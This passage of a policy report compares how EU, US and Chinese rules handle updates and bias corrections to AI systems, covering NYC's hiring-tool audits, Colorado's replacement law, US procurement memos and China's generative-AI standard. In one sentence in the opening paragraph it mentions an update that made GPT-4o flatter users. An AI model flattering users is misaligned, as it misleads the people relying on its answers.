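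The main objection to such a plan is that it protects patients only from the side effects it tests for. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have complied with a plan based on the company's release tests, since none of them measured flattery. The problem is worse for generative systems than for a device that only reads X-rays. In a paper quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA concedes that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing.

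An update can also have side effects in a different product. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. A planned update improves the first system's estimates for elderly patients. The second system is still set up for the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though it hasn't changed. Each provider could follow its own plan and still miss this problem.

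Even the side effects that a plan names can take a lot of data to check. Suppose the old and new versions of the hospital tool disagree on 4% of men's emergencies but are equally good overall. The provider needs about 620 real emergencies to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% significance level, that detection hasn't fallen by two percentage points. Checking ten ethnic or age groups separately would take about 6,200, and there may not be enough records for small groups.

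Requiring a new assessment for every significant change wouldn't solve all of this, because a regulator reviewing the update would often rely on the same tests. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that generative devices may drift without any distinct change, so a rule triggered by changes would miss some declines in performance. She also doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring, since in her experience it has been reluctant to do so with other devices.

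Schnurr would exempt routine updates from the EU test but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Apple and Microsoft, which would gain from a lenient rule, are among the companies that supported the series that published the paper. The periodic check would be useful even under a strict rule, because it would catch a decline of one point a month.

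Advance approval is easiest to defend for retraining like that planned for the hospital tool, where the provider knows which fault it is correcting, can measure the likely harms and can restore the old version within hours. It is much harder to defend for a new underlying model. A regulator could still approve the test procedure in advance, but someone independent of the provider should see the results before patients depend on the new version.

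Releasing an update gradually would help find problems that tests miss, but EU law complicates this for high-risk systems. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr warns that trying an update on some users of an existing product could count as deploying the modified system, which might require the new assessment first. Article 60 offers another route, but it requires a registered testing plan, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved, which a patient with chest pain can't easily give.

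## How rules in the United States and China assess bias and correction

Neither the United States nor China has a general AI law like the EU's. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their hiring tools, and US federal agencies include conditions on bias in their contracts to buy AI. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to correct unlawful output. These rules define bias differently, so an update that satisfies one can conflict with another.

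### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

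The audit's main measure is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio* = *selection rate of a group* / *selection rate of the most selected group*

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The city's rules include a worked example, from which these rows come:

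| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two. In this example, a comparison by sex alone would not have shown the gap between white and Black men.

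The ratios for small groups are unreliable. If one more Native American woman had moved forward, her group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish its size and selection rate. The reference group, which has the highest selection rate of the 14 groups, will often be a small one whose rate is high by chance, and this lowers every other group's ratio.

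Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to correct the tool. US guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a general sign of adverse impact, and the city's calculation is consistent with those guidelines, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Publishing it would still carry some risk, because rejected candidates can sue under other discrimination laws and cite the figure. An audit also remains valid for the full year even if the provider changes the underlying model the next day, a problem that Facchini documented.

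### Who escapes the audit

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV score and an interview equal weight is therefore exempt, even if the score determines many outcomes. The required calculations don't include age or disability. They also leave out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, 250 people in the city's example.

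Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A Cornell University study, summarised in PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, gives this discretion as one reason for low compliance. Another reason is that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender. In early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find, which came to 44 reports.

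Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system "ineffective" after reviewing its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, gives the main findings:

- The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
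- The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.
- Department staff didn't use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

The comparison of the 32 audits is good evidence of poor checking, because both teams examined the same material. It can't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

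The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the city imposed these penalties, an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required yearly impact assessments and made developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged it in court, and a federal judge put enforcement on hold, according to LawFuel. The state legislature then voted by large majorities to replace the law, and the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026.

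The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that process personal data and "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires companies to keep records and disclose how they use such tools, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that it also drops the yearly assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

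The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date. Until the law takes effect, Colorado has no AI-specific duty of this kind in force. After that, a company could fully comply without measuring whether its tool disadvantages anyone.

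### The federal order on "woke" AI

The US federal government uses its purchasing power instead of regulating private products. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

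The order's main example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when generating pictures. This matches Gemini's failure in 2024. The order also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI.

Developers may still build ideological judgements into a model if the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets a supplier meet this condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A published instruction to vary the people in pictures would therefore be easier to defend than a hidden one like DALL·E 2's.

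### What suppliers must document

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, has two levels of documentation:

| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Every language model | An acceptable-use policy; a card describing the model, system or data; guidance for users; a way to report outputs that break the principles |
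| Extra information if the agency needs it | System prompts; the kinds of output that filters restrict; bias tests and their methods; changes made by resellers; changes made to comply with foreign regulation |

The memorandum says agencies should avoid demanding highly sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights. It suggests testing the model with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is closer to Anthropic's test than to OpenAI's.

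Government employees can report a biased answer to the supplier or to their agency. The supplier must offer a contact point, which can be as simple as an inbox, and each agency had to set up a reporting process by 11 March 2026. If the supplier refuses to correct a confirmed breach, the agency can end the contract. Under the executive order, the supplier then pays for removing the system.

The memorandum doesn't set a minimum score for models, so two agencies could judge the same answer differently. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

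The Department of Energy has written stricter terms. Its contract clause appears in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May. Suppliers must:

- test periodically for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias";
- recheck compliance at least once a year, unless the department specifies another interval;
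- correct material bias that the government identifies, at their own expense;
- give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety.

If a supplier misses the deadline for a correction, the department can withhold payment, suspend the faulty function or end the contract. The notice requirement addresses undisclosed changes more directly than anything in Local Law 144. However, the supplier initially decides which changes are likely to matter, and it hands over its test results only when the department asks. The clause also doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

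### Monitoring by the agencies themselves

Federal agencies also have to monitor some of the AI they use. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Examples include AI used to hire federal staff, diagnose patients and decide who receives public benefits.

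For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, then keep testing it and have people review it periodically. Their monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, its data or how people use it. Agencies must also look for harm that may violate civil-rights law. An agency that can't inspect the model can send it queries and study the answers, as an outside auditor would.

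The memorandum counts an update as a "significant modification" if it changes the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Because one new line in a system prompt could meet this test, it is better for bias corrections than the EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models. Agencies must plan in advance how they will reassess a system after such an update.

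Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small pilot projects are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must review the waiver every year and normally publish a summary of the reasons.

Agencies may find these duties hard to meet, given the lack of trusted monitoring methods that Rao and colleagues reported.

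### China's duty to correct

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 14 sets out what a provider must do when it discovers illegal content:

1. Promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, and remove it.
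2. Correct the cause, for example by training the model further.
3. Report the matter to the authorities.

The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain the model so that it wouldn't produce the content again. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* notes that the final version dropped this requirement. The change gives providers more flexibility but leaves assessors without a fixed date by which to check whether the correction worked.

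Article 4 separately requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination. It lists ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health, and applies from choosing training data to running the service. It sets no numerical limit. A single picture of a male doctor is not illegal content, so it would not trigger the duty to correct under Article 14, though thousands of such pictures might suggest that the provider had neglected Article 4.

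The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The 2024 technical document it builds on includes discrimination by sex, ethnicity, age and several other characteristics among those risks.

A single pass rate for all the risks can hide a serious fault. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reports that the test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. If a provider used all 2,000, divided evenly among the 31 risks, about 65 would concern each risk. A model that failed every question on sex discrimination and passed all the others would score about 97%.

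The test also examines outputs one at a time, so it can catch a picture that insults women but not a skew that appears only across many pictures. The standard applies the 90% requirement to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider whose model fails can't pass by adding an output filter. It has to change the model or what goes into it.

The standard also limits refusals. A service must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and must answer everything else. This makes it harder for a provider to improve its pass rate by refusing every question about race or religion. As an example of good practice, the standard suggests keeping a bank of risky questions and rerunning them after each change to the model.

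The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process by which providers register their services with the authorities. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

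Other recent Chinese rules focus less on demographic bias. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has specified how providers must label AI-generated content. Draft rules on human-like chatbots, published that December, would require training data to be more diverse and to conform to "core socialist values" (GMT8 Press, 2025). Neither sets a target for how a system should portray different groups.

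### One update under several rules

| Rule | What it treats as bias | Does it cover image generators? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Unequal selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | No, unless someone uses one to screen job candidates |
| US purchasing rules | Political slant and undisclosed ideological judgements | Partly, and only for government purchases |
| M-25-21 | Unlawful discrimination in high-impact government uses | Rarely |
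| China's Interim Measures | Discrimination on listed grounds | Yes, if the public in mainland China can use them |

(Colorado's new law is also unlikely to cover a picture of an imaginary doctor, because the picture doesn't decide anything about a real person.)

The US purchasing rules are hard to apply to image generators. M-26-04 binds agencies when they buy language models, but for image tools it asks them only to use the guidance "where practicable". But agencies must request information about any language model built into another product, so an image generator that uses one to rewrite prompts could fall under the main rules. The Energy Department's clause covers AI systems as well as language models, so it could also apply to an image generator.

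Suppose a developer sells such a generator to the department, and a test shows that 86% of the doctors it depicts are men. The department could call this demographic bias and demand a correction. If the developer then added an instruction to show more women, a critic could object that it had manipulated sexual representation, which the executive order condemns. M-26-04 repeats the order's neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which gives the developer some room to argue. Its safest course would be to disclose the instruction and limit it to prompts that don't specify the person's sex. If the instruction also changed the sex of the Founding Fathers, the picture would breach the truth-seeking principle even if the developer had disclosed the instruction.

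In China, the same correction would support the duty to prevent discrimination, but the 90% test would probably not register any improvement.

Hiring tools raise a different conflict, because a change that improves an audit result can be illegal. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the vendor lowered the pass mark for women until the tool selected 27% of them, the ratio in its next New York audit would rise to 0.90. But US civil-rights law has prohibited separate cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests since 1991. Removing a criterion unrelated to the job, such as an unbroken work history, could narrow the gap without treating anyone differently because of their sex.

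The two countries' rules conflict most over political content. China's Interim Measures require generated content to uphold core socialist values, so a provider might retrain a chatbot to give the official position on a disputed question. A US agency could reject that version because it isn't neutral, and M-26-04 lets agencies ask which changes a supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. A company selling in both markets would probably need two versions of its model, each with its own baseline and regression tests.
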